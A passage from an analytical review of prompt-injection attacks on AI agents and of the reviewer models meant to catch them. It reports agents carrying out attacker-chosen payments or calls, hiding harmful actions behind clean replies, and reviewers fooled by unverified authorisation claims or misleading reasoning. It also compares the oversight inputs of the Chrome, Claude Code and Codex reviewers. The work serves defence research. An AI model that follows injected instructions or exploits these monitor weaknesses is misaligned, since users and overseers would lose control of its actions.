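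The criticism is slightly too strong for the field as a whole, and the paper itself mentions an exception. Progent checks each tool call against rules that a model writes, and its designers had already tried attacks aimed at that model, which succeeded roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of the time. But the criticism fairly describes the tests in this section. SPA appeared two months after the critique and still relied on a standard AgentDojo attack. AgentDojo was designed to accept new attacks, and Debenedetti and colleagues showed in 2024 that just choosing the best of four standard wordings for each case raised the attack success rate by about 10 percentage points.

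Narisetty and colleagues ran their own adaptive test on Progent using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The test covered eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings, and they repeated it three times.

| Condition | Attack success rate | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, standard attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

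The adaptive attack did slightly worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the changes meant to get past Progent also made the agent less likely to obey the injected instructions. If so, the low success rate is due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. In one of the three settings, no attack succeeded even without a defence. They conclude that the result is consistent with rule-based defences being harder to beat than filters but doesn't establish that they are. They did not test CaMeL or FIDES.

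The criticism applies more to some parts of these designs than others. If the planner never sees the email, no wording in it can change the plan, however well the attacker knows the system. The attacks on the 97 easier banking pairs would mostly fail for this reason. A better attack could still have more effect on the quarantined model's answers, the choice of branch and any text the planner opens. Existing tests also cover these parts least.

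AgentDojo's usual scores are also limited because they treat each attack as a single attempt. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where adaptive attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. An attacker who can send the user a new invoice every day is closer to the hundred-attempt case than the single-attempt one. More attempts don't help the attacker trigger a step that the plan can't contain, but they may well help against a quarantined model that has to read every invoice.

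### Influence on plans, and the missing reviewer

The tests give fairly strong evidence that the timing of the plan matters. Planners that have read untrusted text often serve the attacker, while those that haven't almost never take an extra action for the attacker. The evidence on values inside a correct plan is much weaker, because fewer of the attacks target them and models resisted most of those attacks even with the checks off. An attack success rate close to zero also doesn't rule out influence from the untrusted text, because it can miss half-completed attacks, misleading answers and honest-looking changes that no attacker's goal in the benchmark covered.

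The tests provide even less evidence about reviewers. In CaMeL, FIDES, SPA and the LLMbda agent, a runtime monitor or a checker that follows fixed rules refuses actions. SPA's checker refused about half of all plans, many of them presumably harmless. A good reviewer could be valuable for deciding which of those plans to let through, but no model makes that decision in these tests.

*StepGuard* comes closer to testing a separate reviewer, since it has a guard model check each tool call in AgentDojo before it runs, and measures attack success and completed tasks. But the attack success rate depends on both the agent and the guard, so it can be low even with a guard that approves everything if the agent rarely proposes anything harmful.

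Measuring a reviewer's miss rate requires many harmful proposals and the reviewer's decision on each. It also requires honest proposals that look similar, since a reviewer that refuses everything never misses an attack. Plan-first agents are a poor source of harmful proposals because they produce so few. In 949 attacked runs of SPA with the label checks off, four attacks succeeded, all on the same banking task, so an added reviewer would have had only those four to catch.

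## How often injected content reaches what an agent writes

An outsider can influence what an agent writes by getting it to copy text, include a planted value such as an account number, or make a different choice that leaves no text behind, like the payment to the plumber's old account. Researchers have mostly measured copied text and planted values, which are easier to count.

### Planted values in arguments

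Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, counted an attack as successful only if a string the attacker wanted, such as an email address or a file path, appeared in an argument of a real action. A mention in the agent's reply did not count. The 20 scenarios cover calendars, email, files, access permissions and data deletion, and each has a harmless task with three tool calls in sequence. Rashidi planted an injection in the result of one call at a time, from the first to the fifth, and tested two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The results below are for GPT-4o-mini, with 20 runs per position.

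| Position of the injection | Never reached it | Reached it but did not follow it | Followed it | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 60% |
| 2 | 13 | 3 | 4 | 20% |
| 3 | 13 | 5 | 2 | 10% |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Each success rate is the share of runs that reached the injection multiplied by the share of those that followed it:

Position 1: 0.90 × 0.67 = 0.60

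Position 2: 0.35 × 0.57 = 0.20

Position 3: 0.35 × 0.29 = 0.10

Most of the drop after the first position comes from agents finishing the task before they reach the injection. Rashidi suggests that harmless earlier results may also make an agent more resistant, but the 57% and 29% are four and two runs out of seven, so the difference could easily be chance. The zeros at positions 4 and 5 are even weaker evidence of this, because no scenario needs more than three calls. If the user has asked the agent to open a particular invoice, the agent will almost certainly read it, so the 67% is more relevant than the 60%.

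Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0% at every position. At the first position, it called no tools in 9 of the 20 runs and ignored the injection in the other 11. Even if it read the injection in all 11, that result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. GPT-4o-mini's 60% also depends on the injection's wording, which alone moved the rate between 25% and 75%.

The string test is also imprecise. Rashidi counts web searches as actions, so an agent that looked up a suspicious address would count as compromised. Every injected action also differs from the one that completes the user's task, so a successful injection usually involves both a planted value and a different action.

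*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) scores these outcomes separately while testing a defence that adjusts a model's internal activity as it reads tool results. With the defence off, attacks placed in web pages got the attacker's value into an otherwise legitimate call 81% to 100% of the time. The model Gemma-4-31B did this in 96% of its final tests and made a call the attacker chose in 87%. These rates are much higher than Rashidi's partly because every test shows the model the page directly. The format also matters, since attacks on Gemma inside structured tool records worked only 5% to 11% of the time.

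Russinovich also checked whether injected text leaked into legitimate calls that the attacker hadn't targeted. It almost never did, except in one group of tests where the scorer raised false alarms even without an attack. A reviewer probably shouldn't count on fragments of injected text elsewhere in the plan to reveal an attack.

How often injected content reaches what an agent writes depends heavily on how exact a match has to be. With the defence on, Russinovich tried 24 wordings of each of 18 attacks on argument values. At least one wording manipulated the argument in 13 of the 18 cases, but the attacker's exact text appeared in only one case.

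Sometimes an attacker's number changes what an agent writes without appearing in it. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a user who asks an agent to send a colleague half the cost of a dinner after an attacker has falsified the total. The agent sends half of the false total, so searching its output for the attacker's figure would miss the attack.

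### Changed choices

If no text or value carries over, researchers need a counterfactual test, such as the one Cai and colleagues propose. Their auditing tool first tries to match the text an agent read with the arguments of its action, allowing for rewording. If that fails, the tool has a model predict whether the agent would have acted the same way without that text, though rerunning the agent may give a different result. The 400 test cases can't show how common such influence is, because Cai and colleagues built half of them to contain some kind of untrusted influence.

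Even a perfect comparison would flag many legitimate decisions. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) examines 29 legitimate decisions by agents and estimates whether the user's words or the tools' results contributed more to each. The user's words contributed more in 75% of cases where the user had supplied the value the action needed, but in only 17% where the agent had to look it up. The sample is so small that the true gap could be anywhere from 16 to 94 percentage points.

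An agent's own account of its actions isn't a reliable guide either, so a harmless-looking explanation gives a reviewer only weak evidence that the action was harmless. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), from a team led by the security company Gray Swan AI, reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. About 3% of attempts succeeded, meaning that the agent took a harmful action and gave a final reply with no sign of it. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. These figures exclude attacks that caused a harmful action but showed in the reply, so agents may have taken harmful actions more often.

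These studies don't report how often attacks changed only the agent's choice, with nothing from the attacker in the arguments. The gap is serious because a reviewer would find this kind of influence hardest to see.

### Summaries

Agents often summarise what they have read before acting on it, and injected content may drop out at that point. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, took 100 injections from real web pages and asked 13 models to summarise each page in four formats (5,200 runs). They checked by hand whether the model had followed the injection instead of doing the task.

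| Format of the page | Followed the injection | Run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The small models followed 8% of the injections in plain text. Most of these injections sit in parts of a page that visitors don't see, and Khodayari and colleagues think the other formats preserve clues that the text is hidden, while plain text removes them. The failures, which occurred when pages were too long for a model, probably explain only a little of the difference. Leaving them out raises the HTML rate to about 1.4% and the raw-response rate to 0.3%. This correction is rough because small models were both the most likely to fail and the easiest to fool.

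An agent can repeat an injected instruction without following it. A summary that warns about an injection may well quote it, and a simple text search would count that quote as survival. Models pointed out the injection in 838 runs and followed it in 81. In six runs, the model identified the malicious instruction and complied anyway.

The experiment didn't measure how often an injected claim appeared in an otherwise normal summary. These rates also may not apply to an email written to redirect a payment, because many injections on the web are meant to confuse or expose bots, or to protect a site's content.

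Harmless content drops out of summaries too. In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), a coding agent repeatedly summarised its own session while a memory system kept supplying the same facts. The facts were missing from the first three summaries, appeared in 53 of the next 63, and were missing from all of the following 72. Overall, 38% of the summaries included them, but a short test could have found anything from 0% to more than 80%, depending on when it ran.

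*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) finds that when agents compress a long context into notes for themselves, the notes can add rules that no source contained, so an instruction in a summary doesn't prove that an injection survived. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, tested the summarising step of nine coding agents. Five presented planted text as the user's own words 87% to 100% of the time. The other four never did, though the text sometimes survived in their summaries too.

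### Files passed from one agent to another

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tracks injected content through simulated workplaces and social groups where each person has their own assistant. The assistants can't message each other, but their users ask them to read and write shared files. The content spreads only if one assistant stores it in memory and later writes it into a file, and another assistant reads that file and stores the content in its own memory.

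The researchers ran 30 simulations twice each with one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in a version where the assistants had to preserve the injected content on their own. The content reached a first assistant in 38% of runs, a second in 30% and a third in 12%. Some chains stopped only because the simulation ended, and correcting for this raises the last two figures to 35% and 18%.

Most of the losses came from omission. Assistants that already had the content in memory left it out of 32% of the files they wrote at the first step of the chain, and about 65% at the second and third. When they included it, they copied the instruction word for word in 72% to 80% of the files. The percentages imply about 128 files in total, of which 59 left the content out, 18 changed the instruction's wording and 51 kept it exactly. Only about 14 of the 128 files come from the third step, so the rate there is very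 uncertain.

The main experiments used four other models, and the content reached a second assistant in 57% to 93% of runs. However, something outside the assistants restored the text between hand-offs, so those figures don't measure how well agents preserve it. In these runs, once the content was in an assistant's memory, it almost always stayed there for as long as the researchers tracked it. An assistant that leaves an instruction out of a file may therefore still have it in memory when it chooses its next action.

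*CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar chain of coding agents, each of which started fresh and received only a file from the one before. The injected content survived all five hand-offs with all three models tested. A hand-off counted only if the agent both carried out the attacker's action and passed on an instruction with the same meaning. Fu and colleagues describe this as a demonstration that such spread is possible, not an estimate of how often it happens, so it doesn't contradict the heavy losses in *Share-Borne AI Virus*.

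In both experiments the attack was meant to spread, so the agents had been told to pass the content on. An injection meant only to trigger one payment doesn't need to spread, so its text may reappear much less often.

### Why survival in a file says little about a plan

A file can hold pages of text, but a proposed payment may contain only an account number, an amount, a date and a short note. An injected instruction that can survive in a report would not fit in the account number field. The agent can still enter the attacker's account number there, even if it copies none of the instruction's wording.

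When an agent in a chain of files leaves out an injected instruction, the next agent never receives it, so the content stops spreading along that route. But an agent writing a plan may already have been influenced by the instruction it leaves out. If an email has persuaded the assistant to pay the old account, the attack can succeed without the reviewer reading the email's argument. A 65% omission rate therefore doesn't mean a 65% reduction in the risk to a reviewer.

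The agents that received these files were also workers, not reviewers. They read the files to complete a task, and they had tools and often a memory that could store an instruction. A reviewer has a narrower job and may only be able to answer yes or no, which could make it less likely to obey an instruction in what it reads, but the experiments don't test this. A worker resists the attack if it ignores the injected instruction, but a reviewer can ignore it and still approve a payment to the attacker's account.

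## Experiments on reviewers that read another model's account

Hu's controlled comparison of notes tested reviewers, which the file-passing experiments did not. It shows that what a hand-off omits can sway a reviewer. The study included no injected instructions, so it doesn't show that an attacker swayed one.

### One action and four notes

Each item in Hu's test is a proposed action, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a dashboard, followed by a note. The reviewer must answer APPROVE or REFUSE. Each item has four versions, which differ only in the note.

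| Condition | Note about authorisation |
|---|---|
| No claim | None |
| Marked | "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized" |
| Bare | "this action is authorized" |
| Verified | "VERIFIED: this action is authorized" |

There are 40 risky actions and 16 safe ones. A reviewer should refuse or escalate the risky actions unless they have real authorisation. One is to approve a $9,800 invoice that has no matching purchase order. Hu left out plainly harmful actions because a capable reviewer would refuse them regardless of the note. A reviewer should approve the safe actions, such as restarting a test server that keeps returning errors, whichever of the four notes accompanies them.

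The table shows eleven models' approval rates for the risky actions. For the two hosted models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4o-mini, the rate is the share of sampled answers that were APPROVE. For the other nine, it is the average probability the model gave to APPROVE, so 60% doesn't mean the model approved 24 of the 40 actions.

| Reviewer | No claim | Marked | Bare | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
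| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 67.3% | 78.1% | 85.4% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47.0% | 83.0% | 91.1% | 95.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5% | 49.5% | 87.9% | 93.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 30.4% | 64.8% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2% | 88.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
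| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |

Without the caveat, Llama-3.1-8B's approval rate rose from 5% to 60%, and Qwen2.5-14B's rose from 9% to 98%. The approval rates of both hosted models also shifted by more than 50 percentage points. On nearly every model, the claim without the caveat raised approval about as much as the verified claim did.

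Two different comparisons matter here:

effect of losing the caveat = P(approve | bare) − P(approve | marked)

effect of the claim = P(approve | bare) − P(approve | no claim)

For Qwen2.5-14B, the first comparison gives 97.5 − 8.9 = 88.6 points and the second gives 97.5 − 75.1 = 22.4 points. Most of the first difference comes from the tag, which pushed approval far below its level with no claim. The second comparison is more useful to a designer who can withhold the agent's explanations altogether, as Claude Code's designer does. That difference is positive for all eleven models, from 8 points for Mistral-7B to 96 for Qwen2.5-3B, so none of them meets even the weaker robustness condition, under which an explanation may lower the chance of approval but never raise it.

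The "unverified" tag had little effect on several models. Seven of the eleven were more likely to approve an action with a claim marked unverified than with no claim. Qwen2.5-3B's approval rate rose from 4% with no claim to 99% with the marked claim. Preserving the tag in the hand-off would do almost nothing to protect a system that used Qwen2.5-3B as its reviewer.

The bare note omits both the tag and the words that attribute the claim to another agent. Hu partly separated the two in a further test on three models. With the words "requester-reported" in place of the tag, Qwen2.5-14B approved 87% of risky actions, compared with 16% with the tag (this test used a compressed version of the model, so the baseline differs slightly). Llama-3.1-8B approved 19% with those words and 5% with the tag. Attributing a claim to its source is evidently not enough to make some reviewers treat it as unchecked.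 A longer, explicit warning cut approval to zero on all three models, but the comparison covers only risky actions, so the models may have been refusing everything.

### The effect on safe requests

The tag made reviewers refuse legitimate requests too. On Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered approval of the safe actions from 70% to 40%. This suggests the tag works partly by making reviewers warier of all actions, and that a reviewer can respond to it without being any better at deciding which actions need authorisation.

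Hu also tried the notes on two existing test sets, using nine open-weight models, including the larger Qwen2.5-32B. Adding an unsupported claim that a supervisor had reported the action as authorised raised approval of harmful prompts in WildGuard from 15.6% to 29.8%. In ATBench, which contains proposed tool calls, approval of unsafe items rose from 53.0% to 73.5%. Approval of ATBench's safe items also rose, from about 72% to 86% when the published results are averaged. The claim therefore made the reviewers more lenient towards both safe and unsafe items, and narrowed the gap between their approval rates from about 19 points to 13.

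These rises occurred on every model but were smaller than the biggest ones in the controlled test, probably because many of the items are harmful whether or not anyone authorised them. Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model, went from 58% to 77% on unsafe tool calls.

### How ordinary hand-offs lose the caveat

The controlled test doesn't show whether notes like the bare one occur in practice. To find out, Hu had five models summarise notes that carried the tag and five models compress such notes for an agent's memory. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, then labelled 60 summaries and 250 memory notes without being told which model had written each one.

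The summaries were fairly reliable, and much more so than the memory notes. Between 10% and 13% of the summaries stated the authorisation as fact, or 17% counting those that only weakened the caveat. Nearly all of the summaries that dropped the caveat entirely came from the smallest summariser, Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Model compressing the note | Exact tag missing | Meaning of the tag lost |
|---|---|---|
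| Mistral-7B | 60% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 94% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 90% |

The first column is higher because a note can drop the exact tag and still make clear that nobody has verified the claim. No human labelled the notes, so these figures depend on the models that did. The two strong models agreed on about 93% of the notes, but two smaller models that Hu tried first barely agreed. GPT-4o-mini labelled 75% of the summaries as having lost the caveat, roughly six times the strong models' figure.

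Hu then joined the steps into a pipeline. One component proposed an action with a marked claim, Qwen2.5-1.5B summarised the proposal, Qwen2.5-7B compressed the summary for memory, and a separate reviewer decided.

| Reviewer | Risky actions approved, tag intact → after the pipeline | Safe actions refused, tag intact → after the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% → 81% | 57% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% → 67% | 47% → 0% |
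| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% → 57% | 100% → 0% |

With the tag intact, the three reviewers on average approved 3% of risky actions and 32% of safe ones, a gap of 29 points. After the pipeline, they approved 68% of risky actions and 100% of safe ones, a gap of 32 points. The hand-offs made the reviewers approve far more actions but hardly changed how well they distinguished risky actions from safe ones.

A bare claim of authorisation does not explain the whole rise. Hu examined 15 risky actions per reviewer for which the pipeline had removed the caveat. The claim was also gone in 11 of the 15, yet average approval across all 15 was still 68% to 85%. The four notes that kept the claim can account for at most 27 percentage points of that. In most of these cases, the hand-off had apparently made a doubtful request look ordinary without any false assurance.

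### Repairs that rely on wording

The pipeline's summariser was the least reliable of the five, so Hu replaced it with Llama-3.1-8B. The wording of the caveat then survived in 98% of cases instead of 59%, but reviewers still approved 43% to 48% of risky actions, down from 53% to 58%. With only 40 actions, the 10-point improvement could be due to chance. The better summaries often stated that the action was authorised and only then added that verification was unavailable, so the caveat was no longer clearly about the claim.

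Restoring the tag afterwards helped only partly. When Hu added it to the end of the 15 notes that had lost the caveat, approval fell from 85% to 69% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 73% to 55% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 68% to 41% on Qwen2.5-14B. With the tag intact throughout, approval of the same actions was 8%, 6% and 0%. Placing the tag right beside the claim seemed to work better, but only four notes per reviewer still contained a claim.

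Putting the status in a separate data field didn't reliably protect it either when a model rewrote the note. Qwen2.5-7B kept the field in 85% to 88% of summaries, but Llama-3.1-8B kept it in only 10%, even though it had kept the same caveat every time when it was written in ordinary prose. Hu concludes that the status should be passed along as a structured record tied to the claim, but did not build or test this.

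The easiest fix is to tell the reviewer that only verified authorisation counts. This was unreliable across six open-weight models. The instruction eliminated the effect of losing the caveat on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B but increased it on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Llama-3.1-8B began refusing many safe requests even when the note marked their authorisation as verified.

### Do larger models make the same mistake?

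Most of the reviewers in these tests are small and well behind current models, so the exact rates probably don't apply to a strong reviewer. Experiments with newer models show a similar weakness, but most of those experiments test agents that act on notes, not reviewers that judge another agent's action.

In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a remembered claim and a task that depended on it. Sometimes the claim came from the user, in which case the agent should act on it, and sometimes it came from a source with no authority to permit the action. When the memory left out the source, the agents took the unauthorised action 50.3% of the time and the authorised one 49.4% of the time, so they could hardly distinguish the two. Describing the source in words lowered the rate of unauthorised actions to 40.5%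 and raised the rate of authorised ones to 53.6%. GPT-5.5's rate of unauthorised actions fell somewhat more than average, from 54.3% to 40.6%, but was still far from safe.

A general warning that memory may be unreliable reduced unauthorised actions to 26.2% and authorised ones to 26.1%. As with Llama-3.1-8B, the warning made the agents more cautious but no better at distinguishing authorised actions from unauthorised ones.

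In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) separated errors in an agent's notes from errors in using them. Seven models kept notes on who was allowed to do what as an organisation's permissions changed, again with no attacker. Their notes wrongly showed permission for up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests. The two models that acted on the notes made no mistakes when the notes were correct, but carried out the forbidden action in 99.0% of trials when given the false permissions. A more capable reviewer might be no safer here, because we usually want a reviewer to follow its notes.

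The closest evidence on larger systems that review comes from software security. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether pieces of code were vulnerable, keeping the code fixed while changing the information around it. The description of the task, the supposed author's reputation and an earlier verdict on the code each affected all eight models. On the study's measure, susceptibility averaged 33.2% for the task description, 23.5% for the earlier verdict and 18.4% for the author's reputation. The changes mostly affected how readily the models flagged code as vulnerable, and hardly affected how precise those flags were.

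Some evidence also suggests that the effect isn't universal. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a study by Thornton in which misleading code comments had no significant effect on frontier models across 100 samples. It also cites ALIBI, a study which found that hiding unverifiable comments from the reviewer worked better than telling it to distrust them. Thornton's result may differ from that of Shahriar and colleagues because of where the claim appears, since a strong model can check a comment against the code next to it but can't check an author's reputation that way. A reviewer that sees a payment but not the invoice is closer to the reputation case.

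### PlanGuard's clean plan and second check

*PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) describes a defence that gives its reviewer something trustworthy to compare an action with. A planner sees only the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and writes a set of reference actions, with arguments, that the request seems to call for. A separate agent then does the task and reads untrusted content as usual.

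Before each of the agent's actions runs, ordinary software compares it with the reference set. The software allows exact matches and blocks any action that uses a tool missing from the set. If the tool matches but the arguments differ, a model called the Intent Verifier decides whether the difference is harmless. For example, the planner may have written "last_week" where the agent wrote "lastweek".

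Gong and Deng tested the design on InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 attacks, with DeepSeek-V3.2 in every role. They told the agent to carry out any command in a tool's output, so that the model's own refusals wouldn't hide weaknesses in the defence. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raised an alarm.

| Defence | Attack success, direct harm / data theft | False positives, direct harm / data theft |
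|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9% / 88.7% | Not applicable |
| Rules only | 0% / 0% | 27.0% / 38.0% |
| Rules and Intent Verifier | 0% / 0% | 1.0% / 3.3% |

PlanGuard cut the attack success rate from 72.8% to 0%, with a false positive rate of 1.49%. The rules alone also reached 0%, so the verifier's measurable contribution was to let harmless actions through. That is useful because people are unlikely to keep using a defence that blocks a third of harmless actions. But the result is weak evidence of how well the verifier catches attacks. The users' tasks involve 17 tools and the attacks involve 62 others, so the rules probably blocked most attacks before they reached the verifier.

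The verifier matters more when an attack uses the right tool with the wrong argument, as in the plumber's invoice. Gong and Deng acknowledge that for a request such as "Pay the bill in the email", the planner can establish that the agent should pay, but has no way of knowing the correct account. The account number the agent proposes therefore won't match the reference, and the decision falls to the verifier:

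d = Verifier(u, S, a, r)

Here u is the user's request, S is the reference set, a is the agent's action and r is the reasoning the agent wrote before acting. The email can affect a and r, but not u or S. Neither u nor S contains the right account number, so the only apparent evidence about it is in r, which comes from the agent that read the email.

This is a surprising choice, because Gong and Deng criticise other defences for relying on the agent's reasoning, which they say an attack is likely to manipulate. They discuss attacks on the verifier through text placed in arguments, but not through the reasoning. They also didn't run the verifier on the same actions without r, which would have shown how much it relies on the reasoning. Unlike PlanGuard's planner, the verifier has only a partly clean context.

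Using one model in every role may also make the verifier too lenient. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models judge an action as safer when they believe they took it themselves. PlanGuard's verifier runs separately and isn't told that the action is its own, which should help. But *Self-Attribution Bias* also found signs that models recognise their own answers, so a verifier from another developer would be a sensible precaution.

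### With and without the agent's reasoning

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) isolates the effect of an agent's stated reasoning by rewriting it while keeping the agent's actions and the screens it saw fixed. Nine models judged whether agents had succeeded in 800 attempts at 659 web tasks. Misleading reasoning increased the share of failed attempts that the judges passed, by 20 to 30 percentage points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V in the worst condition. Stronger judges were less affected, but the share still rose by 7 to 8 points for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 in some conditions. A reviewer with a clean context might do worse because, unlike these judges, it couldn't check the claims against the screens, although approving one action is a different job from grading a finished task.

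Warning the judges not to trust the reasoning reduced the increase from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o and from 7.5 to 3 for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Removing the reasoning entirely prevents this kind of manipulation, but judges then missed more genuine successes, by up to 13 points for o4-mini, because honest reasoning helps a judge understand why an agent clicked something.

Removing the reasoning has a less consistent effect on reviewers that check individual tool calls. *ToolRosetta* (2026) removed the agent's stated thought and found that most reviewers that normally read it changed some of their verdicts, by up to 12.5 points on AgentDojo. Claude caught just as many harmful actions, and its rate of wrongly blocked actions fell by 3.2 points because the thoughts had been repeating the injected instructions and setting off false alarms. That rate rose by between 3.6 and 11.9 points for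 Llama, Nemotron and a specialised guard called AgentDoG, and Llama also missed more harmful actions. On a different benchmark, Gemini caught 4.4 points fewer harmful actions without the thought when it also couldn't see the user's request, but did no worse when it could. If that holds for other models, a reviewer that knows what the user asked for may not need the agent's explanation, but only Gemini was tested this way.

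An agent's reasoning can reveal an attack in progress, which is the case for keeping it. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran agents many times from the moment they read an injection. For the small model Qwen3-8B without a reasoning step, 91% of the variation in whether it obeyed was already settled at that moment. With reasoning, only 62% was, so a good deal of the decision formed while the agent was thinking. Monitors built on cheaper models missed much of what the reasoning showed, while stronger ones usually came close to the best possible prediction.

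Jia and colleagues gave those monitors the injected instruction and asked them whether the agent would follow it. A reviewer with a clean context lacks that advantage because it sees only the agent's reasoning. It has to notice that "the account details are current" is suspicious without knowing that the email contained an instruction to change them.

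## Reviewers in Chrome, Claude Code and Codex

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each built a reviewing model into a widely used product. The products differ in how much the reviewer receives of what the agent reads and writes. Chrome's reviewer receives the least, Codex's the most, and Claude Code's is in between.

### What each reviewer receives

Google announced Chrome's reviewer, the User Alignment Critic, in December 2025. The browser's planning model reads web pages and picks an action, and the critic then decides whether that action serves the user's stated goal. Parker doesn't define the "metadata" the critic receives. If the metadata for a payment includes the account number, a value from a hostile page can reach the critic. Without that number, the critic can't notice that the account is wrong. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) described the same input without defining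 it further.

Anthropic launched Claude Code's auto mode in March 2026. Its reviewer, which Anthropic calls a classifier, received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's prose, its descriptions of the calls and all tool outputs. For a shell command, only the command itself remained.

Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, *Permission modes*, describes a slightly different input. The classifier doesn't receive read-only lookups such as file searches, so its input doesn't show which files the agent opened. It does receive CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the project, and, before a command that would discard unsaved work, a report on what the user would lose. A company can have its own software attach notes to a tool's result, and the classifier receives those notes too. None of these additions is the agent's own account, but they are only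 as trustworthy as whoever can edit them. This describes the requests that Claude Code itself sends to the classifier. Anthropic now runs many of the checks on its servers, where the inputs may differ.

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. It normally works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. Since April 2026, users have been able to let a reviewer called Auto-review decide when Codex may go outside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer gets a compact transcript and the exact request, and can occasionally look things up for itself. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) add in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* that Codex shortens the tool outputs in this transcript.

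| Input | Chrome | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | Stated goal | User's messages | User's messages |
| Proposed action | Metadata only | The call itself | The exact request |
| Earlier tool calls | No | Yes, except read-only lookups | Relevant ones |
| Tool outputs or page text | No unfiltered page text | No | Yes, shortened |
| Agent's visible messages | No | No | Yes |
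| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No | No |

In the invoice example, a reviewer like Claude Code's would receive the account number but not the email it came from, while one like Codex's would receive both. Checking the account number against the email would show a match, because the outsider put that number there. The Codex-style reviewer might still notice something odd in the email's wording, though that wording could also mislead it.

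The coding reviewers don't check every action. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project folder without review. In Codex, Auto-review reviews only actions that the sandbox or the approval settings don't already allow. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven.

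### Why the makers chose these inputs

Google wanted to isolate the critic from hostile pages, an idea it took partly from the dual-model design. Parker concedes that this gives the critic less context, but argues that its job is also simpler because it only approves or rejects an action.

Anthropic wanted to keep hostile text and the agent's own attempts at persuasion out of the classifier's input. When it added the agent's messages and tool outputs in a test, the classifier did worse on a set of overeager actions, in which an agent trying to help goes beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

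Anthropic published no figures for these variants, and its set of real overeager actions has only 52 examples, none chosen to represent injections. The comparison is some evidence that extra text can make a reviewer worse at judging overeager agents, but it provides very little evidence about how much safer a reviewer is from an attacker if it never receives tool outputs.

OpenAI mainly argues for having a separate reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the main agent is under pressure to finish its task, so it may treat approval as one more obstacle. They want Auto-review to block actions in which the agent follows untrusted instructions that conflict with the user's. A reviewer that can read those instructions is more likely to recognise such actions, but it also has to resist the instructions.

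Trębacz and colleagues report that human and automated testers found cases in which Auto-review "could be misled into approving commands without user approval". They don't say whether tool outputs, the agent's messages or the commands themselves misled it. Hu's experiments with notes about authorisation make the agent's messages a plausible cause.

### Choices the user never made

The classifier cannot trace where a value came from. Anthropic partly compensates by telling it to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. If the user asks to cancel a job without naming it, the classifier should block the agent from cancelling a job based on a guess.

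This rule would stop the invoice payment whether it was honest or fraudulent, because the user never mentioned an account number. The user would have to approve the payment, so much of the protection would again depend on them checking the account.

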